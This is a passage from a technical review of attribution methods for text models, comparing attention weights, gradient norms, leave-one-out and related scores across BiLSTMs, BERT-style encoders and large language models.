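Removing positions reverses the ranking. Position 1 has the largest weight, but its value is close to the average, so removing it barely changes the output.

The weights tend to dominate both measures when a few are much larger than the rest. This may be why the BiLSTM with softmax has 0.77 for gradients and 0.79 for leave-one-out on IMDb. The distance from the average matters more when the weights are nearly equal. The transformer may have spread its attention more evenly, but Meister and colleagues do not report this.

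The transformer's results with sparsemax are harder to explain. Removing a hidden vector with zero weight leaves the average unchanged, so if most of the weights were zero, τ for leave-one-out should have been close to 1, as it was for the BiLSTM. On IMDb, the transformer's τ was 0.19. Either few of its weights were zero or removing a vector affected something besides the average.

A signed score should better predict the effect of removing an item. *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025) derives the gradient with respect to an attention weight, which is u·hᵢ in the notation used here. Multiplying it by the weight gives αᵢu·hᵢ, which is the hidden gradient times the activation when the weights are held fixed. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested both scores against plain attention on topic labels and review ratings. They removed the top-ranked items one at a time,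 rescaling the remaining weights after each removal, until the predicted class changed.

Ranking positions by gradient or by the product often took fewer removals to change the predicted class than ranking them by attention. In ten of the 16 models with encoders, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking on more than half of the test texts. With the attention weights held fixed, the hidden gradient norm ranks positions exactly as attention does, so the experiment also compares that norm with gradient times activation. Gradient times activation did better, as it did in the earlier filter-removal tests on image classifiers.

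Single removals revealed less. In 84 to 90 per cent of texts, for models with a recurrent encoder and a final attention layer over sentences, neither removing the most-attended sentence nor removing a random one changed the predicted class. Serrano and Smith think this is partly because several sentences may each contain enough evidence for the class. In that case, leave-one-out gives all of them low scores, as it does to the two redundant inputs in Network A.

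### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and substantially different weights should produce a different prediction. The BiLSTM's attention weights did not meet the first requirement on most datasets. To test the second, they shuffled the attention weights of trained models and found that the output often barely changed, even when one weight had been large.

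They also searched for attention weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the model had attended to the word "waste". Moving the attention to "was" gave essentially the same output. They argue that the two words can't both be responsible for the prediction, so a heatmap highlighting either one is misleading. A model that detected diabetes from hospital records was an exception. When it predicted diabetes, changing the attention weights did change the output, probably because a few words were strong evidence.

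Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but rejected the argument from alternative weights. The attention layer learns its weights together with the rest of the model, so the model might never produce weights inserted from outside. The search for alternative weights is also too easy, because it can adjust about 179 weights for an average IMDb review while preserving only one output number. Even if other weights lead to the same prediction, the model's own weights can still be one of several valid explanations.

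They instead trained a complete second model to match the first model's predictions with different attention. On IMDb, one such model had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against misses) of 0.906, almost the same as the original's 0.902. Its attention differed substantially from the original's, but Jain and Wallace's search had produced more extreme differences.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then used fixed attention weights to guide a simple network that sees each word without its context. The network's F1 score on IMDb was 0.905 with weights from the original BiLSTM, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with weights from an adversarially trained model. They conclude that learned attention contains information about individual words. The test does not show that the original model used those words in the same way, so it is better evidence that the weights are useful than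 that they are faithful.

They also checked whether the classifiers needed attention at all, by training models whose attention weights were always equal. The F1 score fell only from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20News and from 0.831 to 0.822 on SST. "Attention is not explanation if you don't need it," they wrote. They dropped 20News from their later experiments and called SST borderline. Meister and colleagues used both datasets, so their IMDb results should count the most, although equal attention weights lowered the F1 score by only about two points there as well.

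Meister and colleagues repeated both kinds of adversarial experiment. Forcing different attention on an already trained BiLSTM reduced its accuracy on IMDb from 0.90 to 0.76, while a newly trained model with different attention still reached 0.90. They suggest that the new encoder had moved the information to other hidden positions. If so, a large gradient at one hidden position may reflect a word elsewhere in the text.

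Both sides accept limits on what the correlations can prove. Jain and Wallace do not treat gradients or leave-one-out as ground truth, and acknowledge that the many irrelevant words in a long text may lower τ. They doubt this noise explains their results, because it should have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out just as much, yet that agreement was usually higher.

### Later studies and larger models

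Lopardo and colleagues prefer gradients to attention because gradients depend on the final layer. For instance, a token with a large attention weight adds nothing to the output if u·hᵢ is zero. However, the gradient norm at hᵢ can also be large in that case, so the advantage of gradients is clearest for signed scores.

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, argue that earlier formal arguments against attention as an explanation are incorrect. They isolate a part of the attention matrix, "efficient attention", that they consider both necessary and sufficient for predicting the output in tasks that depend on context.

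The later study closest to a replication is *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang, 2022). It followed Jain and Wallace's datasets and training code but measured the mutual information between hidden vectors and the output, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. In BiLSTMs with the kind of attention layer that Meister and colleagues used, the hidden vectors with the most attention were generally the most informative, but the rankings became inconsistent when attention weights were close together. This supports attention as a guide to which hidden vectors are informative, but the study did not use gradients, so it does not compare the two gradient norms.

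All of these classifiers are small by current standards. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) notes that the debate mostly concerned BiLSTMs with a single attention mechanism. In a large transformer, several later positions can attend to the same hidden vector with different weights, and information also bypasses attention through the residual stream, so the gradient at that vector no longer has a single attention weight as a common factor. Lopardo and colleagues warn that their formula may not carry over to deeper models.

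More recent work has moved to language models. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) studies models with up to 3.2 billion parameters. It shifts 16 to 24 per cent of the attention to other tokens and checks whether the models' behaviour changes as predicted, a more direct test than correlating importance scores.

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained models with up to 7 billion parameters to keep only about 0.4 per cent of their attention connections without increasing their original training loss. The remaining connections are easier to interpret, which makes it simpler to trace how information moves between positions. This does not show that sparse attention weights identify the important input words.

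## BERT-style encoders: tracing a hidden vector back to words

In a text encoder with many layers, a large hidden gradient norm at position i means the output is sensitive to the vector at that position. Whether the output is also sensitive to word i depends on how that vector relates to the word. Much of the research on this question used BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. BERT gives each token a vector of 768 numbers and updates the vectors in 12 successive layers, using context from both sides of each token.

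BERT also adds special tokens to the text, including a classification token at the start. When researchers fine-tune BERT to classify texts, the classifier usually takes only the last layer's vector for this token as input. The hidden gradient at every other position of the last layer is then exactly zero, even if the words at those positions determined the prediction. Their influence reached the classification token through attention in earlier steps.

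### Mixing and residual connections

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, separate the attention step of a layer into one term for each position. Leaving out constant terms, the new vector at position i is

hᵢ′ = LN(hᵢ + Σⱼ Bᵢⱼhⱼ)

Here hⱼ is the vector that enters the layer at position j. The matrix Bᵢⱼ combines the attention weights from position i to position j with the weight matrices of the attention heads. LN is layer normalisation, which rescales the result. A feed-forward network then processes each position separately.

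The hᵢ outside the sum comes from the residual connection, which adds each position's old vector to the attention output. In *GlobEnc*, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022) cite measurements in which this term dominated, so that within a layer a position's new vector depended mainly on its own old vector and only slightly on the others.

Even slight mixing adds up over 12 layers. If each layer kept 80 per cent of a position's own vector and took 20 per cent from other positions, only 0.8¹², or about 7 per cent, of the final vector would have stayed at its position throughout. The residual connection also preserves any context that earlier layers mixed in, so a vector can change little in layer 8 even if most of its content comes from other words.

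### Hidden Token Attribution

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured this mixing with a method they call Hidden Token Attribution. It differentiates a hidden vector, instead of the model's output, with respect to each input embedding. The share of input token i in the hidden vector hⱼ is

cᵢⱼ = ‖∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ‖ / Σₖ ‖∂hⱼ/∂xₖ‖

The shares for each hidden vector add up to 1. Each derivative is a 768-row block of the encoder's Jacobian, and a backward pass computes one row of every block, so a single hidden vector takes 768 passes. The entropy figures for attention classifiers came from a faster calculation, which differentiated only the length of each hidden vector.

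Hidden Token Attribution measures how much each input token contributes to a hidden vector in the encoder, while the hidden gradient norm measures how sensitive the classifier head's output is to that vector. A token can therefore contribute a large share of a vector that has no effect on the classifier's output.

Brunner and colleagues applied the method to BERT before fine-tuning, on 408 sentence pairs with 21,723 tokens. A token's median share in the vector at its own position was 30.6 per cent after the first layer, 14.4 per cent after layer 6 and 10.7 per cent after layer 12. With about 53 tokens per example, an equal share would be about 2 per cent, so a token still had several times the influence of a typical other token. In the first three layers, the token at a position always had the largest share in its vector, but another token did in 18 per cent of the vectors at layer 6 and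 30 per cent in the last two layers.

Most of the context came from nearby words, although distant words had more influence in the later layers. The classification token instead drew mainly on the tokens around the boundary between the two sentences, probably because BERT was trained partly to predict whether the second sentence followed the first.

Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Telling BERT's Full Story*, checked the method inside single attention heads. They differentiated each head's output with respect to the vectors entering its layer and compared the resulting gradient shares with the attention weights. The mean Pearson correlation was above 0.85 for 90 per cent of the heads. This is a useful check on the calculation, but the two measures had to be related because the attention weight is a factor in the gradient, as it was in the attention classifiers.

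The agreement did not hold when they traced the same outputs back to the input words. BERT's early layers attended mostly to earlier positions and its later layers to later ones, but the input shares were spread much more evenly over both sides. When a late layer attends to a later position, the vector there already contains information from earlier words. A late layer's attention map therefore shows which vectors a position uses, but not which input words contributed to them.

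### Identifying the token

Brunner and colleagues found that a token was easy to identify from its late hidden vector, although a share of about 10 per cent makes the link between the two look weak. They trained a linear map to predict a token's input embedding from the hidden vector at its position, then looked for the closest embedding in the same text. At the last layer, this picked the right token 93 per cent of the time.

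Part of the explanation is that the test requires little information. Identifying one of 53 candidates takes fewer than six bits, and a vector of 768 numbers can hold that along with a great deal of context. The input embeddings also include the token's position, so the map could succeed by recovering the position instead of the word. Brunner and colleagues doubt that position alone explains the result, because earlier work had found that BERT discards much of its positional information after layer 3.

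The two measurements also answer different questions. Identification requires only that some feature of the vector reliably distinguishes the token, while the share compares how strongly the whole vector responds to each token. Suppose that three tokens are single numbers and the hidden vector at position 1 is

h₁ = (x₁, 2x₂, 2x₃)

The gradient norms are 1, 2 and 2, so token 1 has a share of 20 per cent and the other two tokens have 40 per cent each. But the first entry of the vector is x₁, so a linear map can recover token 1 perfectly. The BERT results imply many cases like this, because if 93 per cent of tokens are identifiable and 30 per cent are not the main contributor to their own vector, at least 23 per cent must be identifiable without being the main contributor.

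Like the hidden gradient norm, the share depends on the units of the hidden activations. Multiplying the first entry by ten, and undoing this in the next layer, would raise token 1's share from 20 to 71 per cent. The figure "10.7 per cent of the vector" therefore measures sensitivity in BERT's own units, not an amount of information.

Neither measurement establishes what we can infer about a word from a hidden gradient norm. In the three-token example, the hidden gradients (5, 0, 0) and (0, 5, 0) both belong to position 1 and have a norm of 5, but the first means that the output depends on token 1 and the second means that it depends on token 2.

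### A two-token example

The ranking of two words can reverse between the hidden layer and the input even when each word is the main contributor to its own vector. Suppose that both positions give 20 per cent of their attention to token 1 and 80 per cent to token 2, and that the layer averages the result with the residual. If each token is a single number and the attention weights stay fixed, then

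h₁ = 0.6x₁ + 0.4x₂

h₂ = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂

The coefficients form the mixing matrix. They are also the Hidden Token Attribution shares, so token 1 has 60 per cent of h₁ and token 2 has 90 per cent of h₂. If the output is f = 3h₁ + 2h₂, the hidden gradient norms are 3 and 2, and position 1 ranks first. The chain rule gives the input gradients:

∂f/∂x₁ = 0.6 · 3 + 0.1 · 2 = 2

∂f/∂x₂ = 0.4 · 3 + 0.9 · 2 = 3

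Token 2 now ranks first, because position 1 passes on much of its large gradient to token 2 and receives little in return.

It might seem that anyone who knows the shares and the hidden norms could calculate the input norms. That works only if the contributions point the same way. Changing the output to f = 3h₁ − 2h₂ leaves the shares and the hidden norms as they were, but alters the result:

| Output | Hidden gradient norms | Input gradients | Input gradient norms |
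|---|---|---|---|
| 3h₁ + 2h₂ | 3 and 2 | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
| 3h₁ − 2h₂ | 3 and 2 | 1.6 and −0.6 | 1.6 and 0.6 |

In the second case, token 1 ranks first at both layers. The terms can cancel, so the norms alone give only an upper bound on each input gradient norm.

### Decoding hidden scores into words

A high score at a hidden position can also reflect a property of the whole sentence. Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021), in *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, trained small models to predict sentence properties from the average of a sentence's hidden vectors, then scored each position by the product of gradient and activation. For sentence length, the highest scores in the later layers went to full stops and to the separator token that BERT puts at the end. The vectors there had retained information about their position in the text,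 which most other vectors had lost.

Hidden gradient norms could not have revealed this. The small models average the hidden vectors over positions, so the gradient is the same at every position, as in GoogLeNet's last block.

Hou and Castanon (2023), in *Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers*, use the model's own word predictions to assign the score at each position to words, instead of assuming that the score at position i belongs to word i. They first compute gradient times activation at a middle layer. They call this score Grad-CAM, although their formula does not average the gradients over positions as the image method does. They then feed the hidden vectors to the language-model head, the part of the pretrained model that predicts masked words. At each position, the head gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, which determines how much of the position's score goes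 to that token if it occurs in the text. For example, if "awful" has a probability of 0.7 and "dog" 0.1, and both are in the text, they receive 70 and 10 per cent of that position's score.

The experiments used RoBERTa, a model with the same design as BERT, on film-review sentences (SST-2) and news stories on four topics (AG News). The revealing test starts with a fully masked text, uncovers the highest-ranked tokens first and tracks the classifier's accuracy. The hiding test masks the highest-ranked tokens first. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve, which should be high for revealing and low for hiding.

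| Score | SST-2, revealing | SST-2, hiding | AG News, revealing | AG News, hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation at the embeddings | 0.797 | 0.713 | 0.853 | 0.804 |
| Decoded from layer 6 | 0.854 | 0.617 | 0.895 | 0.739 |
| Decoded from layer 8 | 0.836 | 0.660 | 0.867 | 0.782 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.804 | 0.756 | 0.897 | 0.661 |
| Random ranking | 0.748 | 0.770 | 0.829 | 0.841 |

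Layer 7 did best on SST-2, with 0.867 and 0.609. The middle layers beat the embeddings in both tests on both datasets, but on AG News integrated gradients did better than any decoded layer. The integrated gradients for SST-2 came from a larger version of RoBERTa, so the comparison on that dataset is less direct.

Hou and Castanon conclude that the later part of the network contains the information most relevant to the task, while gradients that run back to the embeddings also pick up word order and syntax. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears from the table. The decoded scores differ from the embedding scores in both the layer and the decoding step, so either could have caused the improvement. The best layers were also known only after the tests. With a plain gradient score on AG News, the embeddings had a revealing score of 0.883, compared with 0.866, 0.891 and 0.847 for layers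 5, 6 and 7, so a user who picked the wrong layer would have lost accuracy.

The decoding step can also mislead, because the head's probability for a word is a prediction and may not match the word's influence on the hidden vector. In the three-token example, a head that used only the first entry would assign the whole score to token 1, even if the output depended on token 2.

They also counted how many of the 50 highest-ranked tokens for one class were among the top 50 for another. On SST-2, the decoded scores produced no overlap, while integrated gradients ranked "dumb", "stupid" and "tedious" highly for both positive and negative reviews. Less overlap makes the explanations easier to read but doesn't make them more faithful, because a classifier may use the same word as evidence for different classes in different contexts.

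### Norms of vectors instead of gradients

Hidden Token Attribution is too slow for routine use. GlobEnc, developed by Modarressi and colleagues, replaces the derivatives with the lengths of the vectors that each layer adds together. The contribution of position j to position i is the length of the vector that j adds to i. This vector includes the residual when i and j are the same, and the calculation accounts for both of the layer's normalisation steps. These lengths form a matrix for each layer, and multiplying the matrices across layers gives each input token's contribution to the final classification vector. The method leaves out the direct effect of the feed-forward networks.

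The reference was the length of the entry-by-entry product of gradient and input. On SST-2, raw attention combined over the layers had a mean rank correlation of −0.11 with this reference. The correlation rose to 0.44 with vector lengths, to 0.73 when the measured residuals were added, and to 0.77 when both normalisation steps were added as well. The residual therefore matters a great deal when tracing vectors back to words. Including only the first normalisation step lowered the correlation to −0.21, apparently because a few extreme weights in one step offset those in the other.

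For single layers, their reference was an adjusted version of Hidden Token Attribution:

‖∂hᵢ′/∂hⱼ ⊙ hⱼ‖

Here ⊙ means that each derivative is multiplied by its activation. This corrects for the size of the incoming vector, which plain gradients leave out. If x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3 in the two-token example, then h₁ = 0.6 + 1.2, so token 1 supplies a third of the value, although its unadjusted share is 60 per cent. The adjusted score still has no sign, so it can't show that two large products cancel. Computing this score for 256 sentences took about two hours, whereas all the vector-length and attention methods together took five seconds.

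Ferrando and colleagues tested faithfulness by removing the top-ranked tokens and measuring the drop in the probability of the predicted class, because agreement with gradients does not show that either method is faithful. They also proposed ALTI, which scores each term by how close it is to the sum of all the terms. Unlike length alone, closeness takes direction into account. They measure it by adding up absolute differences, which limits the influence of a few very large entries. The table gives the average drop for BERT, and a larger drop is better. The task in the last column is to predict whether a masked verb is singular or plural.

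| Score | SST-2 | Yelp | IMDb | Verb number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient norm | 0.204 | 0.083 | 0.192 | 0.284 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 | 0.111 | 0.214 | 0.315 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.118 | 0.207 | 0.251 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.255 | 0.308 | 0.372 |

GlobEnc beat the input gradient norm on the two datasets with long reviews and lost on the other two. ALTI did best on all four, although it measures only how much each word contributes to the final vector and does not use the classifier's output. For these models, tracing the vectors forward predicted the effect of removing words better than differentiating the class score did. The usual caution about removal tests applies.

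### Larger models

BERT has 110 million parameters, and these studies are now mostly of historical interest. Recent work on larger language models, which read text from left to right, gives a much stronger identifiability result. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that, under standard random initialisation and training, different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last token. In billions of comparisons across six language models, they found no two prompts with the same vector. Their algorithm recovers the exact prompt from one layer's vectors at all positions. It works from left to right, testing candidate tokens at each position until the vector matches.

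If the last vector identifies every token in the prompt, then being able to identify a token from that vector isn't evidence that the vector mainly represents that token. The proof also doesn't show how easily the information can be extracted. *Rep2Text* (2025) describes decoders that rebuild 16-token passages from a single last-token vector. With Llama-3.1-8B, sentence structure and meaning were easiest to recover from around layer 10, and names from layer 15. In one example, a decoder recovered the subject of a list of films submitted for an Academy Award, but changed the 37th awards to the 80th.

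A vector can also represent a larger unit than its own token. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) reports that when language models received text one character at a time, between 51.1 and 96.8 per cent of the ordinary word tokens could be recovered from the hidden vectors, depending on the model and dataset. A large hidden gradient at a single letter's position may therefore concern a whole word.

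Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, repeated the comparison between vector lengths and gradients on Qwen2.5-0.5B. For each input token, they added up the norms of the Jacobian blocks that link it to the logits at every later position, then compared these totals with attention weighted by the length of what each head writes. Over 85 documents, the mean rank correlation was 0.635 after they removed the effect of token position. Without the length weighting, it was 0.534. They argue that the two measures agree if the heads' contributions do not systematically cancel. But these totals cover all output positions, so they don't show which words a particular hidden vector depends on.

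*DePass* (2025) addresses single vectors. It splits each hidden vector into one part per input token and carries the parts forward through the layers, so that their contributions to a logit add up to that logit.

A gradient method can also avoid the 768 backward passes by following only one direction in the hidden vector. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) does this for the final vector y, from which a language model computes its next-token probabilities. One of its scores is the norm of the gradient of y's length with respect to each token embedding. This score takes one backward pass and needs no target word. Liu and colleagues tested it on six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters by replacing the highest-ranked embeddings with zeros and measuring the fall in the log-probability of the correct word. On passages whose last word depends on distant context, the average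 fall for Qwen2.5-1.5B was 1.86, compared with 1.68 for the gradient norm of the correct word's logit and 0.35 for a random ranking. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the fall was larger than with the logit's gradient norm in eight, often by a small margin, and smaller in three.

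## Large language models: gradient norms at the token embeddings

A language model reads text as tokens, each identified by an integer index in a fixed vocabulary. The model's output has no gradient with respect to this index because the index is discrete, with no token between 512 and 513. Researchers therefore take the "input" gradient one step later, at the token embedding.

Token embeddings are isolated points in the embedding space, so a small step along the gradient almost always produces a vector that matches no token and that the model never receives as input. Replacing one token with another moves the embedding much farther. To first order, swapping a token with embedding e for one with embedding e′ changes the output by g·(e′ − e), where g is the gradient at e, but this estimate may be inaccurate over such a distance.

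The gradient norm at a token's embedding can reflect the effect of swapping the token even when gradient times input is zero. Suppose a token has the embedding e = (3, 0) and the gradient there is g = (0, 2). The gradient norm is 2, but gradient times input is 3·0 + 0·2 = 0. Moving the embedding to zero changes only its first entry, which has no first-order effect on the output. Swapping the token for one with the embedding (3, −1) would lower the output by about 2.

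### Reducing the gradient to one score

The gradient at an embedding has hundreds or thousands of entries, but ranking tokens requires one number per token. The L1 norm adds up the absolute values of the entries, the L2 norm is the Euclidean length, and the mean keeps the signs. Gradient times input multiplies the gradient and embedding entry by entry and adds up the products, but some studies take the Euclidean length of these products instead, which removes the sign.

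| Score | e = (3, 0), g = (0, 2) | e = (1, 1), g = (2, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| L1 norm of the gradient | 2 | 4 |
| L2 norm of the gradient | 2 | 2.83 |
| Mean of the gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient times input, summed | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times input, length | 0 | 2.83 |

Papers often call both of the last two scores "input × gradient", although they disagree completely about the second token.

Earlier studies of smaller text models give no general rule for choosing a reduction. Atanasova and colleagues (2020) found gradient methods generally more faithful than methods that perturb the input, and Zaman and Belinkov (2022) usually found the same in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*. Bastings and colleagues (2022) planted artificial shortcuts in real datasets and checked which methods detected them. They concluded that faithfulness depends on both the model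 and the task, according to *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2024).

Zaman and Belinkov compared reductions on two multilingual encoders, mBERT and XLM-R, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They assumed that a faithful method gives similar scores to matching words in a sentence and its translation, so they correlated the scores for English words with those for their counterparts in Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French. They also removed the top-ranked words and measured the drop in the probability of the predicted class.

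| Score | Correlation across translations | Drop after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, mean of absolute values | 0.568 | 0.308 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.566 | 0.316 |
| Gradient times input, mean | 0.059 | 0.295 |
| Gradient times input, length | 0.720 | 0.315 |
| Activation, length | 0.697 | 0.311 |

Averaging the absolute values ranks tokens exactly as the L1 norm does, so the first two rows show that L1 and L2 hardly differ. Averaging the products ranks tokens exactly as summing them does, so the third row is ordinary gradient times input, which did badly across translations. The length of the activations, which does not depend on the output, did almost as well as the best gradient score. A method can apparently do well on this test by responding to stable properties of words, whether or not they affected the prediction. The removal test separated the scores by only about 0.02.

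To make removal tests more reliable, Madsen and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa with half of each training batch masked at random rates from 0 to 100 per cent, so that the model would be familiar with masked text. They then repeatedly masked the tokens with the highest scores, recomputing the scores each time, and measured how far the model's performance fell below its performance with random masking. A larger area between the two performance curves indicates a more faithful score.

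| Score | Film-review sentences (SST-2) | Synthetic questions (bAbI-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| Gradient, L1 norm | 12.1 | 28.5 |
| Gradient times input, signed | −3.7 | 19.7 |
| Gradient times input, absolute | 7.1 | 27.3 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 51.6 | 40.2 |

The norms beat both versions of gradient times input, which reverses the pattern in most of the image experiments. On SST-2 the signed product did worse than a random ranking. Signed leave-one-out and signed integrated gradients did far better than the norms, so signs are still useful, but a single gradient at the embedding estimates them poorly. The choice of baseline may be one reason. Replacing a token with the mask token moves its embedding e to the mask's embedding m, so the first-order effect is g·(e − m), where g is the gradient, and gradient times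 input leaves out m.

Madsen and colleagues represent each token as a one-hot vector, with a 1 for the word present and a 0 for every other word in the vocabulary. Gradient times input has the same value for this vector as for the embedding, but the gradient norm differs because it combines the derivatives for every word in the vocabulary. Their results for norms may therefore not carry over exactly to the norm at the embedding.

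### Jacobian Scopes

All these scores are computed from the gradient of one chosen output, usually the logit of a target word. But a language model predicts a distribution over its vocabulary, and in translation or open-ended writing many next words may be acceptable. Jacobian Scopes, Liu and colleagues' method from the previous section, lets the user choose which aspect of the prediction to explain.

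Let y be the model's final vector at the last position, after the last normalisation step. The logits are z = Wy, where the unembedding matrix W has one row for each word in the vocabulary. Let Jₜ be the Jacobian of y with respect to the embedding of token t. For a chosen direction v, the score is

influence of token t = ‖vᵀJₜ‖

This is the ordinary input gradient norm of the number v·y with v held fixed, so one backward pass gives the scores for all the tokens. In one example on a workstation graphics card, the backward pass took 0.027 seconds and the forward pass 0.069.

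Liu and colleagues propose three directions:

- **Semantic Scope** uses the row of W for a target word. Then v·y is that word's logit, and the score is the usual input gradient norm.
- **Fisher Scope** uses the direction in which a small movement of y changes the predicted distribution most.
- **Temperature Scope** uses y divided by its own length, which makes the score the gradient norm of ‖y‖.

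Fisher Scope measures changes in the distribution by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Its gradient at the original input is zero, because the divergence is at its minimum there, so the first useful term is quadratic. If δ is a small change to the embedding of token t, then

KL ≈ ½ δᵀJₜᵀFJₜδ, with F = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W

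Here p is the vector of predicted probabilities and F is the Fisher information matrix. Its eigenvectors u₁, u₂, … are directions in the space of y, and its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … measure how sensitive the distribution is to movement along each one. Averaged over all directions of δ, the divergence is proportional to Σᵢ λᵢ‖uᵢᵀJₜ‖². Fisher Scope keeps only u₁, the direction with the largest eigenvalue. In Llama-3.2 1B, this direction accounted for about 37 per cent of the sum of the eigenvalues on average. Including up to 256 directions improved the removal results only slightly, and each direction requires its own backward pass.

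With a vocabulary of two words, the formula becomes

F = p(1 − p)(w₁ − w₂)(w₁ − w₂)ᵀ

where p is the probability of the first word and w₁ and w₂ are the rows of W. The leading direction is then w₁ − w₂, and Fisher Scope ranks tokens by the gradient norm of z₁ − z₂, the log-odds. The log-odds kept a steady gradient in Network B where the probability had saturated, and Fisher Scope avoids output saturation for the same reason. The factor p(1 − p) belongs to the eigenvalue, which the score drops. Adding the same term to every logit also leaves F unchanged, whereas it can change the gradient of a single logit.

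Temperature Scope relies on the fact that doubling the length of y doubles every logit, which sharpens the prediction. If the direction of y stays fixed, entropy falls steadily as the length grows, so ranking tokens by their effect on length gives the same order as ranking them by their effect on entropy. But changing a token also changes the direction of y, and the score misses any change in confidence that this causes.

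Normalisation makes this omission more serious. Llama, Qwen and Gemma models scale the final vector to a fixed length and then multiply each entry by a learned weight. The length of y can vary only because these weights differ. If the weights were all equal, Temperature Scope would give every token a score of zero.

Liu and colleagues illustrate Semantic Scope with a prompt from which Llama-3.2 guesses a person's politics. The token "Columbia" had the most influence on the logit for "liberal", and "the South" had the most on the logit for "conservative". They present this as evidence of possible political bias. However, the norm has no sign, so it shows that the logit for "liberal" is sensitive to "Columbia" but not that "Columbia" raised it. Replacing "Columbia" with another word and comparing the logits would show whether it did.

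Temperature Scope was used for number sequences, where the model spreads its prediction over many neighbouring values, so no single value is a natural target. When Llama-3.2 continued a chaotic series, the most influential tokens lay in earlier stretches that resembled the most recent one. This fits an existing conjecture that language models forecast by finding the best-matching pattern in the history and copying what followed it.

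### Removal tests on six models

Liu and colleagues tested the scores on 1,000 passages from each of two datasets. LAMBADA contains stories whose last word is predictable only from the wider context. IWSLT2017 contains German passages from talks with their English translations, and the model had to predict the last word of the translation. They ranked the tokens by score, replaced the embeddings of the top 5, 10 and 20 per cent with zero vectors, and averaged the fall in the log-probability of the correct word. A larger fall indicates a better ranking. The table gives the results for four of the twelve combinations of model and dataset.

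| Score | Llama-3.2 3B, LAMBADA | Qwen2.5-3B, LAMBADA | Gemma-3 4B, LAMBADA | Gemma-3 4B, translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69 | 1.39 | 1.50 | 1.34 |
| Gradient times input, length | 1.12 | 1.39 | 1.70 | 1.17 |
| Semantic Scope | 1.16 | 1.34 | 1.78 | 1.06 |
| Temperature Scope | 1.17 | 1.55 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| Fisher Scope | 1.17 | 1.41 | 1.81 | 1.20 |

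A fall of 1.81 cuts the word's probability to about a sixth of its original value, while a fall of 0.29 leaves it at about three quarters. Local gradients, which describe the effect of very small changes, therefore also identify tokens that matter under much larger ones.

In ten of the twelve combinations, the best of the Scopes was significantly better than both integrated gradients and the length of gradient times input. One comparison was inconclusive, and integrated gradients did better on Gemma-3 4B translation. Picking the best Scope separately for each combination favors the Scopes, but Fisher Scope alone had a higher average than both alternatives in eleven of the twelve, though only by 0.02 to 0.11.

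The results do not show whether the norm or the product is better. Semantic Scope, the plain norm, beat the length of gradient times input in six of the twelve combinations, winning on both Llama models and losing on both Qwen models. The comparison left out the signed sum, although it is the first-order estimate of the effect of replacing an embedding with zero. Liu and colleagues also reduced integrated gradients to a length, so their results do not apply directly to its usual signed form.

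They call it perhaps surprising that Fisher and Temperature Scope, which use no target word, did so well on a test that measures the probability of one particular word. They suggest that the tokens that shift the whole distribution are also the ones that its likely predictions depend on. Part of the explanation may be simpler, since a word's log-probability depends on its logit relative to all the others, while Semantic Scope considers only the word's own logit. The gradient norm of the log-probability would have been a fairer target-specific comparison.

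The results also depend on what replaces the removed tokens. A zero vector is not the embedding of any word, so Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with each model's padding token. A Scope then came first or tied for first in all twelve combinations. On Gemma-3 4B translation, the fall for integrated gradients shrank from 1.34 to 0.42, below Fisher Scope's 0.46 and Temperature Scope's 0.48. Integrated gradients measures contributions relative to zero embeddings, which may be why it did well when the test also used zeros. Another possible cause, suggested by Liu and colleagues, is that Gemma-3 mixes layers that attend only to nearby tokens with layers that attend to the whole text. But the padding test barely separates the methods on Gemma-3 1B, where all five were within 0.02 of one another on each dataset.

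### Attention sinks

In many language models, attention heads give large weights to the first few tokens, called attention sinks, regardless of what those tokens mean. Much of the computation passes through them, so they can have large gradients even when their meaning is irrelevant to the prediction. In a test with random number sequences, Temperature Scope gave elevated scores to tokens near the start, which Liu and colleagues attribute to attention sinks.

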